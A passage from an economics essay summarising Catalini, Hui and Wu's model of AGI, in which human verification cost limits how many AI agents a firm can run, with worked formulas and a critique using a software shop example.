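Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a more general account of why cheap code doesn't automatically pay. They argue that as agents make more kinds of work almost free, what limits a firm is how much of that work people can verify. In their model, computing power steadily lowers the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying it depends on people:

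*cost to verify = wage × time until the result shows ÷ the checker's experience*

The shop can check an exported order file in minutes but may need a year to learn whether a new discount scheme keeps customers, even if an agent wrote the code for both in an hour. Under the model, a firm should hand over a task when an agent costs less than a person and the firm can afford to verify the result. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are dangerous because firms will be tempted to hand them over anyway.

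The model also sets a ceiling on the number of agents:

*largest number of agents = harm the firm will tolerate ÷ (share of work that goes wrong × share nobody verifies)*

Suppose a firm will tolerate as much faulty, unchecked work as one agent could produce full time. If 10% of its agents' work goes wrong and it verifies 80% of all their work, it can run 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 agents. Verifying 90% would allow 100, and verifying half would allow only 20. These numbers are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate how much of its agents' work goes wrong. But the formula shows that a firm can't decide how many agents to run from their price alone. It should also spend more on checking as it adds agents. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do the reverse when someone else pays for the failures.

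They predict that a firm may shrink to one director with many agents, plus experts who check the work and accept liability for it. Coordinator and middle-management jobs would disappear first. In their model, checking also becomes more expensive over time if juniors no longer get the practice that turns them into experts.

This is theory, with no data from firms, and its prediction of tiny firms doesn't follow for every business. If the shop's agents already produce more than its engineers can check, another agent only adds to the computing bill, while another engineer adds surviving changes at $230 each, the earlier example's figure with clean-up included. The shop should hire as long as it has changes to make that are worth more than that. If better tests later halve the time each check takes, it could do the same work with about half the checking hours, or keep everyone and do twice as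 much. Which option pays depends on how much more software its customers would use.
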